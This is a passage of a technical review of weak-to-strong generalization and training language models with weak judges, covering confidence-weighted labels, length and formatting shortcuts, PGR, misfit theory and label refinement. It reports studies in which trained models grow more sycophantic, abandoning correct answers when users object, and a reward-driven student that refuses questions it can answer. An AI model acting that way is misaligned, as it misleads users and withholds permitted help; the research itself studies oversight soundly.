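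The paper compares students trained on the small labeller's weighted labels with students trained on every human label in the dataset. The labeller was trained on only 30% of the human labels and supplied the rest itself. Students trained on its weighted labels did better in seven of eight comparisons. With OPT as the student, they averaged 68.8%, against 66.4% for students trained on all the human labels. With Qwen, the averages were 70.6% and 65.1%.

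### How far to trust these results

Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and the differences are often small compared with the variation between runs. For example, the paper reports 61.8% in one experiment and 71.1% in another for the Qwen student trained with human labels on the combined helpful and harmless data, although both experiments appear to use the same models and data. Training on the top 30% of pairs gave 71.3%, which is well above the first result but about the same as the second.

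The baseline may also differ between students. Before DPO, each student learned to imitate the chosen answers, and the labeler who chose them varied by condition. If each student's score is a win rate against its own starting point, a student that started worse has an easier opponent. The choice of grader seems to matter less, since Afzali and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare answers and got the same order on average in the main comparison.

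Human labels are also noisy. If people label 75% of pairs correctly, roughly in line with the estimates Im and Li cite for the helpful and harmless dataset, an equally accurate labeller with independent errors will agree with them on only 62.5% of pairs. The small model, which agrees with the human labels on 63.8% of pairs, could therefore be about as accurate as the people whose labels it learned from. This is plausible because a model that small has little capacity to memorize their mistakes.

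Some of the confident disagreements support this reading. In one pair, responding to a question about which foods curb the appetite, one answer recommends salads, whole grains and beans, while the other discusses drinking water and exercise. The human label favors the exercise answer, but the small model favors the salad answer with a weight of 0.9995. Another pair, with a weight near zero, consists of two identical answers, so a student could learn nothing from it. These are only a few examples, but they show how confidence could be a better guide than a single person's label.

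The labeller's confidence is useful only on pairs like those it trained on. When Afzali and colleagues had the labeller judge new answers from the student during training, the student scored 55.1%, compared with 61.3% when it trained on the fixed pairs. With a separate reward model as the judge, the student scored 85.3%.

### When the judge is confidently wrong

Choosing pairs by confidence assumes that a confident judge is usually right. Suppose a judge is most confident when one answer is much longer. In 300 of 1,000 pairs, the answers differ greatly in length, and the judge always picks the longer one, which is right 60% of the time. In the other 700, length plays no part, and the judge is less confident but right 65% of the time. Keeping only the most confident 30% of pairs lowers the judge's accuracy from 63.5% to 60%. It skews the lengths much more. The judge picks the longer answer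 in about 650 of the 1,000 pairs, but in all 300 of the selected ones. A student trained on the selected pairs would therefore learn much more about length than about quality.

Weighting does not fully protect against a badly trained labeller, because the weights come from that labeller's scores. Afzali and colleagues tested this by adding examples to the labeller's training data in which a harmful answer was marked as the better one. As their share rose from 5% to 20%, the harmlessness score of the student trained on weighted labels fell from 69.3% to 65.1%. With the older, unweighted method, the score fell further, from 70.1% to 62.2%.

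Ordering pairs by model size carries a similar risk, since the larger model may differ from the smaller one in ways that have nothing to do with quality. Curci and colleagues work out how strong such a shortcut can be. If a fraction $p_c$ of the chosen answers has some feature, such as a bulleted list, and a fraction $p_r$ of the rejected ones has it, then someone who looks only at that feature can guess the label with accuracy

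$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If 90% of the chosen answers and 40% of the rejected ones contain bulleted lists, picking the answer with a list, and choosing at random when both or neither has one, identifies the chosen answer 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't change this figure. In pairs from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B, the chosen answer was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in a dataset that used many models and a language model judge.

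Curci and colleagues kept the prompts from that judged dataset but replaced its answers with ones from a single pair of models. Six students all improved on average when trained on the original data. When trained on the Qwen3 pairs, three of them got worse and the others gained far less or nothing. A seventh, OLMo 2 1B SFT, gained 4.8 points from the original data and lost an average of 0.1 from the single-pair datasets. Yet during training, students ordered the single-pair answers correctly much more often than the judged ones, which suggests that they had learned to tell the answers apart by something easier to learn than quality.

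Length can't be the whole explanation, because pairs from OLMo 2 models had no length bias and still produced poor students. Style may be another part of it. On school mathematics questions, a simple classifier given only formatting features, such as bold type and hash signs, separated chosen from rejected answers well for one pair of OLMo models and perfectly for another pair of models. Curci and colleagues didn't remove these features and retrain, so the link to the poor results remains circumstantial.

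It is unclear why Geng and colleagues had so much more success with the same idea. Curci and colleagues never tried the pairing of Qwen 2.5 3B with 1.5B that worked best on Tulu. In that dataset the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the student couldn't gain from writing more. Most of the students in the later experiments, though not OLMo 2 1B SFT, had also already been through full post-training, which left less room for improvement. For now, a developer can't assume that any large model paired with any small one will work.

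Some differences between two models can't be seen in individual pairs. Blank and colleagues measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO, and the size-ordered half of the data caused most of the rise. Training on the size-ordered pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and reversing their labels produced 0.6%. Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Almost none of the pairs contain a user correcting the model, so no judge could have spotted the problem by reading them one at a time.

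The safety results are less clear. Qwen 2.5 3B resists fewer attempts to talk it out of its safety rules than the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 49% against 78% on one test, so ordering the pairs by size gets them backwards for safety. The Tulu student trained on these pairs fell from 88% to 62%. But it also fell to 73% with the Llama pairs, where the larger model was more resistant, and to 69% with the original GPT-4o-judged data. Something other than the order, perhaps the choice of prompts, must account for part of the drop.

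Mixing more models is a partial remedy. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by their benchmark results and drew each pair from two different tiers, without using a judge. A model in the middle tier then wrote the chosen answer in some pairs and the rejected one in others, so its habits no longer revealed which answer was chosen. Three of four students improved more than they had with single pairs of models; Gemma 2 2B, for example, gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8. The fourth did not improve, and all four did much worse than with the judged data. Mixing also can't remove a habit that better models share. If strong models generally write longer answers, the chosen answer will still tend to be the longer one.

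Whether pairs were selected by size or confidence, researchers can detect a shortcut based on length without expert labels by comparing how often the chosen answer is the longer one before and after selection. If the share rises from 55% to 80%, the selection has mostly kept pairs whose answers differ in length.

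## Models that outperform the weaker model that labelled their data

A student model can become more accurate than the weaker model that labelled its training data, which researchers usually call the teacher. This effect is called weak-to-strong generalization. The teacher tends to fail on the same kinds of hard example every time, and a student that fitted its labels perfectly would fail on them too. To do better, the student has to disagree with the teacher, mostly where the teacher is wrong. If the teacher's errors were random flips instead, the student's higher accuracy would be unsurprising, because the right rule would still fit the labels best.

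### How much of the gap students recover

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave the effect its name. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, with a small model standing in for the people. They fine-tuned the small model on correctly labelled examples and had it label new ones, and a much larger pretrained model then trained on those labels. To find the larger model's ceiling, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

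$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

In one experiment on photographs, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was right 56.6% of the time. A student model trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. The student trained on AlexNet's labels therefore recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 41.5%. A less capable student reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels but had a higher PGR, 57.8%, because it reached only 63.7% with correct labels. This makes PGR a poor way to compare students whose accuracy with correct labels differs.

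The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to ten million.

| Task | Typical gap recovered | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 yes-or-no language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Best first move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | Falls |
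| Which of two chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Roughly constant |

The preference result matters most here because the student in that task is a reward model learning from a weaker reward model's labels. If the small model is right 60% of the time and the large one could reach 70% with human labels, recovering 10% of that gap brings the large model to only 61%. Random errors in the human labels used for testing can't explain the low figure, since they shrink the gain and the gap by the same factor. Burns and colleagues did not train a chatbot with these reward models, so it is unknown how much the small gain in accuracy would have helped in training one.

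Another limitation of PGR is that it measures progress from the teacher's accuracy rather than the student's own starting point, so a student can beat its teacher and still be worse than it was before training. On chess, some students with much weaker teachers did worse than the same model without any fine-tuning. For anyone deciding whether to train on a weak judge, the untrained student is the more useful comparison.

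### Drawing out what the student already represents

Burns and colleagues think the large model has already learned most of the relevant concepts in pretraining, so the weak labels only need to indicate which one to use. If so, the large model should gain most on tasks whose concept is prominent in its internal activations. Making the concept more prominent should also increase the gain, even with the same labels.

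In one experiment, fine-tuning a model on weak labels made the truth easier to extract from it, even though many of the labels were wrong. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, learned from correct labels and averaged 72% on a selection of the language tasks. The same kind of probe reached 78% when the model had first been fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

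In the second experiment, on preferences, the student learned to continue the conversations in the dataset before it trained on weak labels. It wasn't shown which answers people preferred. This extra training raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. However, some answers in the conversations may have come from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned something from the text that the teacher couldn't have taught it.

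If the student already represents the concept, it may help to let it overrule its teacher. Burns and colleagues tried this with a confidence loss, which replaces each weak label with the target

$$(1-\lambda)\,f_{\text{weak}} + \lambda\,\hat f_{\text{student}}$$

where $f_{\text{weak}}$ is the teacher's probability of "yes" and $\hat f_{\text{student}}$ is the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. The weight $\lambda$ rises to 0.75 for the largest students. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student's answer is "no", the target is 0.175, so training strengthens the student's disagreement. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But the rounding step relies on knowing roughly what share of the answers should be "yes", so the method suits tasks with only a few possible answers.

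Pretraining may have inflated these results, because the models had probably seen questions similar to the test questions, with answers written by people. A system that goes beyond human ability would have no such examples to learn from. The photograph experiment avoids part of this problem because its students had learned only from unlabelled images.

### Correction by neighbouring examples

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how a student can correct labels that are wrong every time. Their teacher is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives it no label. A positive review that praises a film's horrible monsters therefore gets the wrong label.

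A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly, including its mistakes. That is harder for a student that represents paraphrases similarly, because many reviews that say much the same thing as the mislabelled review have correct labels. Reproducing the wrong label would mean getting those reviews wrong too, so the student fits the labels better overall by ignoring the mistake.

The theory predicts correction only where the wrong labels have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Let $\alpha$ be the teacher's error rate on one class of reviews and $d$ the share on which the student disagrees with the teacher. The number $c$ measures how well the two groups connect: any sizeable share $s$ of the correctly labelled reviews must have neighbours among more than a share $cs$ of the mislabelled ones. If the student gives neighbours the same label and fits the teacher's labels reasonably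 well, then

$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

The bound guarantees an improvement on the teacher when $d$ is below $\tfrac{3}{2}c\alpha$. Lang and colleagues estimated $c$ with paraphrases written by language models and trained a simple classifier on text representations from a pretrained network. The last column below uses a slightly tighter version of the bound.

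| Reviews | $c$ | Teacher's error | Student's error (worst of five runs) | Upper bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 37% |

The student corrected its teacher only on negative reviews, the one class where the theory guaranteed it would. It also did fairly well on reviews containing neither word, with errors of 16% and 29%, although its training data included no such reviews. The experiment is a good test of the theory because the prediction could easily have failed, but it covers only one dataset and uses an approximate method to estimate $c$.

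*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this theory and attributes the student's gain to examples that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. The teacher uses the easy pattern to label these examples correctly, and the student learns the hard pattern from them. For instance, a judge that can only spot invented sources will still correctly label many pairs where the answer without invented sources also has the sounder argument. A capable student could learn to judge arguments from those pairs. On this account, the gain depends on how many such examples the dataset contains, which a developer can influence.

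### Stopping before the student learns the errors

A student may also outperform its teacher because training ends early enough. In that case, its accuracy should rise and then fall as training continues. Burns and colleagues saw this when the gap between the models was large. In the preference task, the decline began before the student had seen any example twice, so it must have been learning the pattern in its teacher's errors rather than memorizing individual labels.

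Stopping training when accuracy on correct labels peaked would have raised PGR by about 5 points on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks. A developer without correct labels would have to stop when accuracy on held-out weak labels peaks. On the language tasks, PGR was about 10 points lower with this method than with correct labels, because the held-out labels contain the same errors as the training labels.

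*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses when overtraining undoes a student's gain over its teacher. The paper uses artificial images built from easy signals, hard signals and noise. The teacher is a linear network that can only guess when an image has hard signals alone. Such images made up 30% of the data in the simulation, so the teacher's accuracy was 85.1%. The student is a nonlinear network that could in principle classify every image correctly.

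With 75 labels, the student memorized all of them and was about as accurate as the teacher. With 2,000, it again fitted every label, including the wrong ones, but became more accurate than the teacher. With 20,000, the student was nearly perfect early in training, while its predictions still differed from the teacher's wrong labels, but further training made it worse. Once a student fits the correct labels, they have little further effect on it. The mislabelled hard images continue to affect it, and because they share the hard signals, they undo what the student has learned about those signals. Oh and colleagues prove that the early gain occurs, but they only observe the later decline and explain it informally.

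A similar pattern appeared with pictures of handwritten digits, some of them made very faint. The student was 1.4 points less accurate than its teacher with 500 labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The student's accuracy varied by 1.2 to 4.0 points between runs, so the drop from 2.4 to 0.7 is suggestive at best.

### Too little data to copy the teacher

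All the students so far had some advantage over their teacher, such as a better representation or a shorter training run. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can improve on its teacher without any such advantage. In their first setting, both models are linear regressions with the same features, and both train until they fit their data exactly. The student learns from $m$ examples that the teacher labelled. If $m$ is smaller than the number of weights, many settings of the weights fit the examples, and training picks the smallest. The student therefore loses part of what the teacher learned, and it outperforms the teacher if this removes enough of the teacher's error without removing too much of the signal.

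Suppose the true signal has strength 1 and the teacher's squared error is 0.2. A student whose examples pass on 95% of the signal and half of the teacher's error has an error of 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. With fewer examples, which pass on only 60% of the signal and 10% of the teacher's error, the student's error is 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.42. With enough examples to pass on everything, the student reproduces the teacher and its error is 0.2.

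The student therefore beats its teacher only for an intermediate number of labels. The range depends on how the variation in the inputs is spread across directions and on how noisy the teacher's training labels were, and it can split into two separate intervals. Zeinalpour and Najafi also study students with more features than the teacher. In some of those cases, features are the scarcer resource, and then more labels help. They call the scarcer resource the active bottleneck.

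Linear regression is very different from a language model, but Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues that found a similar effect in language models. Beyond some point, more labels from a weaker teacher eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable.

More data gives the student a better chance to learn any errors that follow a pattern, which complicates the third premise of the argument for weak judges, that enough data lets errors cancel. If a judge makes both random and patterned errors, there may be a best dataset size, beyond which more labels make the student worse.

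### Errors that are hard to copy

The four explanations are compatible, and each requires the teacher's errors to be harder to learn than the truth. Burns and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence stating the teacher's verdict to every prompt, which made the errors trivial to copy. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%, and even with the confidence loss it fell from around 80% to 4.6%.

In the ordinary experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teacher's errors than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to copy them. This is consistent with the idea that a better representation makes the errors harder to fit. Theory for regression links the size of a student's gain over its teacher to how far the student fails to fit the teacher's labels. People's errors may be easier to copy than a small model's, since language models learn from vast amounts of human writing. Burns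 and colleagues list this as a reason their results could be too optimistic about human supervision.

### Learning which labels to trust

A developer can also try to remove the wrong labels. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels on which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. That is consistent with the gains that Afzali and colleagues got from confident pairs, since their small labellers agreed with people on only about 62% of pairs.

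*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses a separate small network instead of the teacher's stated confidence. The network uses the teacher's internal activations at the end of an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. It learns from one set of questions with known answers, then scores the teacher's answers to other sets. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers. The table gives average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests of general knowledge.

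| Training data | OLMo 2 13B, taught by OLMo 2 1B | Qwen3 14B, taught by Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the teacher's own accuracy) | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| None (the student's own accuracy) | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Random weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Labels the teacher was most confident about | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| Most trusted labels | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Across eight students, trusted labels did as well as correct ones in five cases, significantly better in one and significantly worse in two. The students already far outperformed their teachers before training, so performance gap recovered (PGR) would be misleading. The Qwen student, for example, would have scored 78% before any training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure how much each student improves over its untrained performance. Random weak labels gave the OLMo student 12% of the benefit of correct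 labels, and trusted ones gave it 96%.

On the general knowledge questions, 98% of the labels selected from the Qwen teacher were right, so these results are weaker evidence about correcting errors than they seem. They do show that a weak model's activations contain good evidence about which of its answers are correct. The method needs correctly labelled questions in the same format, and it worked less well when the format changed.

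The results in mathematics are harder to interpret. A teacher that solved only 4.3% of the test problems supplied the reference answers for GRPO training on another set of problems, on which it may have done better. An 8-billion-parameter student improved from 18.9% to 26.6% with the teacher's trusted answers, to 26.0% with randomly chosen answers from the teacher, and to 27.4% with correct answers. Since the randomly chosen answers gave most of the benefit, much of the improvement may not have depended on accurate labels.

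### Imitation holds up where DPO breaks down

Most of these students learned to predict labels or imitate answers. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* that preference training can fail where imitation succeeds. They trained one copy of a small model to write demonstrations (example answers) and another to judge which of two answers is better. A larger student imitated the demonstrations, then went through several rounds of preference training with DPO, in which the small judge compared pairs of the student's answers.

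Imitation made the student more accurate than the demonstrations in all four settings, which covered school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. The student was still much less accurate than when it imitated correct demonstrations. Adding DPO after imitation helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the student worse. DPO did improve the student when a perfect judge compared the answers, and helped most when the demonstrations were also correct.

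Ye and colleagues propose that the same judge edit the demonstrations instead, a method they call iterative label refinement (ILR). They split the demonstrations in half and train a model on each half. Each model then answers the prompts from the half it hasn't seen, so it can't repeat errors it has memorized. If the judge prefers the new answer, that answer replaces the old one, up to 15% of the dataset per round. They then train a fresh student on the edited demonstrations. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter student's accuracy on school mathematics with a 2-billion-parameter teacher and judge.

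| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| DPO, comparing new answers with demonstrations | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The DPO runs used only the 15% of comparisons on which the judge was most confident. Training on all comparisons gave an accuracy of 32% after one round. Robust DPO didn't help, probably because it corrects for randomly flipped labels, while this judge's errors follow a pattern.

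The judge's comparisons were still useful. When Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations without using the judge, students got worse on every task. So the failure comes partly from how DPO uses a weak judge, not only from the judge itself.

### Why preference training is more fragile

Preference training can exaggerate a flaw that imitation would only copy, as it did with the bold headings in the experiment by Geng and colleagues. It could also amplify a slight but consistent bias in the judge.

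The usual protection is a higher $\beta$, which holds the student closer to the reference model. Ye and colleagues found that low values worked best with a perfect judge, but with the unreliable judge only a narrow range of higher values gave any improvement. Here, though, the reference model had learned errors from the bad demonstrations, so a high $\beta$ also made it harder for the student to move away from those errors. ILR avoids this conflict by training a fresh student each round.

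The pairs may also have been too hard for the judge. It had learned to distinguish correct answers from poor ones written by partly trained versions of the small model, but DPO required it to compare two answers from a more capable student. ILR used an easier comparison, between a student's answer and an existing demonstration. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because performance also declined when DPO used pairs of that kind.

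DPO did better in a trial with people. Workers wrote 1,000 demonstrations, spending a minute or two on each, and spent up to a minute on each comparison. With a low $\beta$, DPO improved a 70-billion-parameter student quickly and then levelled off, while ILR kept improving it over both rounds. Ye and colleagues suspect that the comparisons were fairly reliable, since people can often recognize the better answer even in a hurry.

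Weak preference labels succeeded under easier conditions. Geng and colleagues built pairs with a wide gap in quality, and Afzali and colleagues had their small labeller judge pairs like those it had trained on. Neither group trained the student with repeated rounds of DPO on its own answers, and most of their tests did not require the judge to check a calculation.

The student's starting point may also matter. The main student that Geng and colleagues used had already learned from good demonstrations. Ye and colleagues report results for a perfect judge with good and with bad demonstrations, and for an unreliable judge with bad ones, but not for an unreliable judge with good ones. That experiment would show whether weak comparisons alone make DPO fail, or only when the student also has bad demonstrations to unlearn.

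## Which of a judge's errors the student inherits

A student can copy a judge's error only if it can represent that error. Suppose a simple student predicts the judge's score from two features of an answer: whether its sources are real and whether it is long. If the judge favors long answers, the student can learn that bias exactly. But if the judge favors British spelling, which is unrelated to either feature, the student cannot represent the bias, and it averages out over many answers. The same judge can therefore train one student well and another badly, and the more accurate of two judges may train the worse student if its errors are ones the student can represent.

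### Copied and filtered error

This split is exact when the student is linear, meaning that its score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and when training minimizes the average squared difference from the judge's scores. Write the judge's score as the true score plus an error $e$. Part of $e$ is something the student can represent, $e_{\text{copied}}$, and the rest is $e_{\text{filtered}}$. With unlimited data,

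$$\text{judge's error} = \|e_{\text{copied}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{filtered}}\|^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = F + \|e_{\text{copied}}\|^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the average square over all answers. $F$ is the student's floor, the squared error it would have even after training on true scores, because true quality may depend on things it can't represent. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

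$$\text{gain over the judge} = \|e_{\text{filtered}}\|^2 - F$$

There are no cross terms because a least-squares fit leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with every feature the student has. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proved the result for students that can represent the truth, for which $F = 0$. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) extended it to students with a floor and to several judges at once.

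In the opening example, suppose judge A adds 2 points for British spelling and subtracts 2 otherwise, while judge B adds 1 point to long answers and subtracts 1 from short ones. Half the answers use British spelling, half are long, and the student's floor is 0.5.

| | Judge's error | Copied | Filtered | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A (spelling) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Judge B (length) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

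Judge A has four times the error of judge B, but its student has a third of the error of judge B's student. Judge B's student has more error than judge B itself.

A student without a spelling feature can still partly reproduce judge A's preference for British spelling by rewarding length, if answers in British spelling also tend to be longer. When the correlation between British spelling and length is $r$, the student copies $4r^2$ of the error. At $r = 0.5$ that is 1, so judge A is no better a teacher than judge B.

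### What the misfit can and can't tell a developer

Charikar and colleagues define the misfit as the average squared difference between the trained student's scores and the judge's. They prove that if the student can represent the truth, its error is at most the judge's error minus the misfit. The proof applies to any convex set of rules, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of two of its rules. The student is the rule in the set closest to the judge, and the truth is also in the set. In the triangle formed by judge, student and truth, the angle at the student is therefore at least a right angle, which gives the bound. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the student's improvement over the judge closely matched the misfit.

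*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends this result to classification with the usual cross-entropy loss. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) proves a version that holds on average over training runs, in which the gain can fall short of the misfit by a residual term. This term is zero when the student's predictions match the average of the judges that could have produced that student.

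A developer can measure the misfit without knowing any true scores, but it is informative only if the floor is near zero. If the judge is perfect and the student has a floor of 0.5, the misfit is 0.5, yet the student is worse than the judge by 0.5.

Even with a floor of zero, the misfit measures how far the student has moved from its judge, not how good the student is. If a judge has an error of 10 and the student filters out 6, the gain is 6 and the student's error is 4. If a judge has an error of 1 and the student copies all of it, there is no gain, but the student's error is only 1. Choosing the judge with the largest gain can therefore produce a worse student.

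### Why correct labels are needed to choose a judge

Li and Cai give an example in which knowing the exact size of each judge's error isn't enough. Two judges have squared errors of 8 and 2, which average 5, and the student's floor is 2.

| | Student of the judge with error 8 | Student of the judge with error 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge's error filtered, second's copied | 2 | 4 | 3 |
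| First judge's error copied, second's filtered | 10 | 2 | 6 |

Unlabelled data can't always distinguish such cases, however much of it there is. A variant of another of their examples has three features, each worth +1 if present and −1 if absent: real sources ($u$), obedience to instructions ($v$) and brevity ($z$). True quality is $u + v + 2z$ if brevity is good for the task and $u + v - 2z$ if it is bad. The first judge scores only sources and the second only obedience, so each has an error of 5 whether brevity is good or bad.

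The student can only multiply the blend $u - v + 2z$ by a single weight. Learning from the first judge makes that weight positive, because the blend rises with $u$, and learning from the second makes it negative. If brevity is good, the first judge's student has an error of 4.8 and the second's has 7.5. If brevity is bad, these figures swap. The answers, the judges' scores and the trained students are identical in both cases, so no method without true scores can pick the right judge more than half the time in both cases.

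A few correct labels settle the matter. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the two students' scores, and $f$ the true score. Averaging over answers, the first student's error minus the second's is

$$\text{mean}(s_1^2) - \text{mean}(s_2^2) - 2\,\text{mean}\big(f\,(s_1 - s_2)\big)$$

Unlabelled answers supply the first two terms, so only the last requires true scores. In the brevity example, the product $f(s_1-s_2)$ is zero for half the answers and has the informative sign for the other half. One exact label is therefore enough half the time, and five are enough 97% of the time.

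With $m$ judges, at most $m-1$ such averages are unknown, no matter how many features the student has. Li and Cai prove that if the judges' weights are chosen from $n$ correct labels, the student's expected error is at most $v^2(m-1)/n$ above that of the best mixture, where $v^2$ is an upper bound on the average squared label. With four judges, 300 labels and $v^2 = 1$, the difference is at most 0.01. This approach needs far fewer correct labels than training the student on correct labels alone, provided some mixture of the judges captures most of what matters.

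These results assume a linear student, squared loss and the same training procedure for every judge, and the paper tests them only on synthetic data. The simple split fails even for some linear students. If regularization makes a student learn only half of any signal, a perfect judge trains a student whose scores are half what they should be, and a judge that doubles every true score trains a perfect student.

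The theory fits a language model less well, because the model's features change during training. With enough training, the model could represent almost any of the judge's errors, so whether it copies a particular error depends partly on how quickly it learns that error. The squared-loss identity also doesn't cover most preference training, which uses the order of two answers or rewards for the student's own answers. The equations are useful for explaining how a judge's accuracy and its value for training can differ, but not for predicting the result of a particular run.

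### Errors about an answer and errors about a kind of question

Language models seem to copy some of a judge's errors and ignore others. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used GRPO to train students with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

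A judge's errors about single answers hardly spread to new questions. On training questions, judges accepted their own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. The students had mostly memorized which wrong answers their judge accepted on each training question. A control experiment used an arbitrary rule that accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern to learn. After training, the rule accepted over 80% of its student's wrong answers on training questions but about 35% on new ones.

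When a judge is wrong about a whole kind of question, the error spreads to questions the student never trained on. One judge, with its threshold set to accept only 35% of the untrained student's answers, rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student then refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind whose answers it had known. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so it hadn't forgotten the capitals.

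They confirmed the cause by changing the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand and leaving the rest of the 750 verdicts alone. The Llama student refused 31% of the unseen former capitals when all 12 were accepted, 85% when only four were rejected and 97% when all 12 were.

The student can also exaggerate the errors it copies, which a least-squares fit never does. One judge rejected 84% of the student's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The student trained on it refused to answer 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. The reward scheme probably explains much of this. Refusing earned 0.5, while correct answers earned an average of about 0.16 for former states and 0.54 for present-day ones. A student that maximizes its reward should therefore nearly always refuse questions about former states and nearly always answer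 those about present-day ones.

### Judges that make different mistakes

If a student filters out errors that it can't easily represent, judges that differ more from the student should be more useful. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tests 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The judges had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion. The paper measures how much more often two models make the same mistakes than their accuracies would predict.

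Students gained much less from judges that resembled them, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Most of that correlation reflects the difference in accuracy between judge and student. After controlling for this difference, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounts for about an eighth of the remaining variation. Nobody has yet made a judge less similar to its student without changing the judge's ability, so the evidence for a causal effect is limited.

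A judge that differs from the student can help in two ways, and the equations for copied error describe only one of them. The student may answer correctly where the judge is wrong, or it may learn from the judge to answer questions it would otherwise get wrong. To separate these effects, the researchers trained another copy of each student on correct labels. The student trained on the judge's labels was right on 71.9% of the questions that this copy got right and the judge got wrong, and on 42.2% of those that the judge got right and the copy got wrong.

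The second figure suggests that the student learned from the judge as well as overruling it. But two training runs of the same model will also differ on some questions by chance, and many of the tasks have only two possible answers, so part of the 42.2% may be luck.

### When the judge and the student see different mixtures of data

A student can also copy errors that the judge learned from a misleading pattern in its training data. A classifier may learn to recognize cows by the grass around them and then fail on the minority of cows photographed in a desert. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, ask whether a student trained on such a judge's labels can overcome this.

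In their theory, again for linear models, a student with enough labels beats its judge whenever the share of minority examples is the same in both models' training data. If the shares differ, the student may do worse than its judge no matter how many labels it has.

Suppose the minority makes up a share $a$ of the judge's data, a share $b$ of the student's and half of the test. If the judge uses one background feature and the student represents backgrounds in an unrelated way, their errors are proportional to

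$$\text{judge: } 2 + \left(\tfrac12 - a\right)^2 M, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + (b-a)^2 M$$

where $M$ measures how sharply the judge's background feature separates the two groups. With $M = 20$ and $a = 0.4$, the judge's error is 2.2. The student's is 1 if its data has the same 40% share, but 2.8 if the minority share is only 10%.

Such a student copies the judge's average error across the backgrounds in the student's own data. This average is smallest when the data has the same mix of backgrounds as the judge's training data, much as a fitted line is most reliable near the middle of its data.

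In tests on four sets of images, the judge had trained on imbalanced data, and its students outperformed it when their own data was equally imbalanced. Their advantage shrank as their data became more balanced. The judge and the test stayed the same, so the students were getting worse. Balancing the student's data is good advice when the judge learned from balanced data, but it can make the student worse when the judge's data was imbalanced.

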